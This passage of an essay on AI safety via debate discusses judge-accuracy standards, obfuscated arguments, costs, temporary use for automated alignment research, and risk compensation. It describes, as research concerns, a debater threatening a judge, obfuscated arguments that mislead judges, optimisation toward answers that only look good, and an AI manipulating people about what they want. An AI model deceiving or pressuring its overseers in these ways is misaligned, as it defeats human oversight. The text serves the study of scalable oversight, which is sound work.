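The two standards lead to very different experiments. Suppose debate raises judges' accuracy from 60% to 65%. Researchers would need about 1,500 debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If judges spend ten minutes on each debate, that takes about 490 hours, and judges using debate would still be wrong 35% of the time. In the same 490 hours, judges could instead spend more than eight hours on each of 59 debates. If they got all 59 right, their error rate on such questions would probably be below 5%,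 because judges with a higher error rate would do this less than one time in 20.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* shows how far apart the standards can be. A judge answered questions about a passage it couldn't see, after reading arguments from a model that could. Training raised the judge's accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments scored about 67%. The trained judge clearly beat that baseline but still got more than one in five questions wrong.

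The update also proposes a more demanding test. Researchers would train debaters and a judge together on tasks with known answers, then stop training the judge and move the debaters to a new kind of task. If the judge became reliable on the new task as the debaters improved, its skill at judging would have carried over. Developers need that to use debate where nobody has the answers.

In this version of debate, the judge can leave a question undecided when neither side makes a complete case, which the researchers intended as a defence against obfuscated arguments. A related talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, sets the goal that people should ultimately understand why each answer they rely on is correct. That would confine debate to arguments a person can follow. Experimenters need to report how often the judge decides as well as how often the judge is right, because a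 judge who settles only 5 questions out of 100 could meet Barnes's standard and still be of little use.

Human judges also have to follow the rules under pressure. Barnes told Filan that her team had assumed they would. She and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had imagined a debater that drops the subject and tells the judge they will suffer horribly unless they pick its answer. She wanted researchers to practise by having people follow instructions while something tries to talk them out of it.

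Irving's priorities were to build datasets that probe obfuscated arguments and to run more experiments with people. He invited outside researchers to collaborate and pointed them to AISI grants of up to £200,000. Researchers could use the datasets to find the subjects where obfuscated arguments are hardest to tell from honest ones, then assign their best judges to long human debates on those subjects.

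Supporters of human experiments should give up on debate as a general method if well-trained judges keep choosing answers that both debaters know are wrong, even after researchers have improved the rules several times. If judges get nearly all such questions right against debaters who have practised obfuscation, pessimists should change their minds, at least about the subjects tested.

### What reliability costs

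Even if debate works, developers may be able to get reliable answers with fewer resources. Pfau expects models to give usable answers to loose questions anyway, so he thinks the value of debate depends on the resources needed to make those answers more reliable.

Suppose a model gives good research advice 90% of the time. Training it by debate costs $10 million and raises this to 94%, while spending the same amount on examples written by experts raises it to 93%. Debate then costs $2.5 million per percentage point, and the examples cost about $3.3 million. The comparison could change for further improvements, because the remaining mistakes may be harder to remove. It also counts all mistakes equally, although a percentage point is worth much more if it removes deliberate sabotage than if it removes slightly bad advice.

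In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about experiments with human and AI debaters, Michael (2024) expected debate to need as much investment as companies already put into training on human feedback. He had found that models weren't very good at judging or debating, so people would have to supply a lot of feedback. Small experiments may therefore make debate look less cost-effective than it would be at full scale. But if debate still costs more per mistake avoided than other methods after serious investment, developers who want it for reliability should use those methods instead.

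### Using debate for a time

Debate could be useful even if it eventually fails. In *Why I'm excited about Debate*, published in January, a month after Barnes and Christiano's result, Ngo (2021) called debate probably the most exciting safety research direction. He argued that AI systems that only answer questions could do much of the research needed to make more independent systems safe. The answers would need to be accurate enough to reveal a coming catastrophe, which should be much easier than getting the truth about every subtle question.

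Ngo gave three reasons not to be discouraged by obfuscated arguments. First, the physics problems were chosen to be counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with doctorates in physics, so experts might learn to refute the misleading arguments with a few weeks' practice. Second, he thought the OpenAI team expected too much in trying to reach everything a model knows. Third, the debaters couldn't yet make empirical predictions, which he thought had helped science far more than argument alone. If two debaters disagree about whether a beam will hold a certain weight, a test can settle the question no matter how many subclaims they have made. This works when the test is quick and safe, but carrying out a plan is not a safe way to test whether it is harmless.

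Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied in the comments that people can reliably recognise good arguments only when the search for bad ones is limited. Suppose an answer's rating is its true quality plus an independent error. Both follow bell curves with an average of zero, but quality has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 10. On average, an answer rated 11 then has a quality of only 1, and the other 10 points are error. A system that searches harder for high ratings will therefore find more and more answers that only look good.

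Ngo agreed. He hoped that debate would let people evaluate more complex arguments than they can now, and would fail only after helping them find a better method, but he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified. Another commenter suggested that judges would be safer assessing each step of an argument separately, as in a mathematical proof. That could protect them from persuasive language, but an obfuscated argument can still win when every step the judge sees is true.

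Temporary use of debate is more practical now that debate training has produced better solutions to mathematics problems than training on a weak judge alone. Developers could use it to reward work that no program can check, including alignment research by AI systems. Some supporters argue that debate needs to work only until it has produced a system that can align its successor. Critics answer that nobody knows whether debate will keep working until then.

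Alignment research is also hard for humans to judge. Irving warned in 2025 that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, and that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". That optimism would help a debater who defends a flawed new scheme, even without an obfuscated argument. In the interview with Reed, Irving expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. People can usually tell whether a model's work is good before that shift, but afterwards models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. He thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, which leaves little time for a temporary method to lead to a permanent one.

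Michael doubted that even complete success would solve alignment, because people's instructions often differ from what they want, and what they think they want often differs from what they would want after careful thought. He therefore rejected the argument that a truthful model is enough because we could ask it what to do. A judge who sees only the instruction can't reward a model for closing either gap. Michael proposed experiments in which an AI system helps people work out and state what they want, and people then look back and say whether the new statement is better. He acknowledged that a system could manipulate them into saying yes. Debate may therefore be more useful for deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion than for deciding what an AI system should aim at.

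Developers who use debate this way can detect when it stops working by hiding known flaws in research papers like those the models produce and measuring what share the debates expose. If that share falls as the models improve, developers should stop relying on debate for that work before the models' research becomes too difficult for experts to check by other means.

### Whether partial oversight encourages more risk

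Some critics think research on debate could make the world less safe through risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety measure makes them feel protected. Debate might remove the failures that are easy to see and leave the more dangerous ones, so developers would feel much safer than they were. They might then move faster, trust automated research too readily, or stop pressing for stronger safeguards and international agreements.

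Suppose each new generation of models has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and debate halves it. If reassured developers release three generations in the time they would have released one, the total risk rises from 4% to about 5.9%. If they still release only one, the risk falls to 2%. So whether the objection holds depends on how much developers speed up releases.

Defenders of debate research reply that the same reasoning would be an argument against most safety work in other fields. Engineers who added seat belts to cars probably spent little time worrying that people would drive faster, and such measures still reduced the overall danger. One defender thought that stopping all work on safer AI would hardly slow the field, and put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%. On this view, debate has little to do with the lack of stronger measures, because they are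 unlikely anyway.

A critic agreed about other fields but thought AI was different because developers can build systems they don't understand. The known problems may therefore be only a small part of the danger, and developers may not be able to recover from a single failure. The critic also thought catastrophe was likely without strong international coordination, whatever technical researchers did. Almost any reassuring result looks harmful to someone who believes this. The defender believed technical work could reduce the danger even without such coordination, so the two disagreed about much more than debate.

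Christiano took a middle position in 2021, when someone asked how his research might turn out to be harmful. He said it might give cover to irresponsible projects, make people worry less about alignment, or encourage companies to deploy AI sooner by making it more useful to them. But he thought people making a serious effort to do good should usually worry much more about their work not mattering than about it doing net harm.

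The objection applies more to work that raises benchmark scores than to experiments that find where obfuscated arguments start to win. A higher score may reassure developers without showing them when debate will fail. The experiments give developers a reason for caution, and the critic welcomed work of that kind. Supporters of debate should take the objection more seriously if developers begin to cite debate as a reason to drop other safeguards, such as limits on what a model can access, and critics should worry less about risk compensation if developers adopt debate and keep those safeguards.
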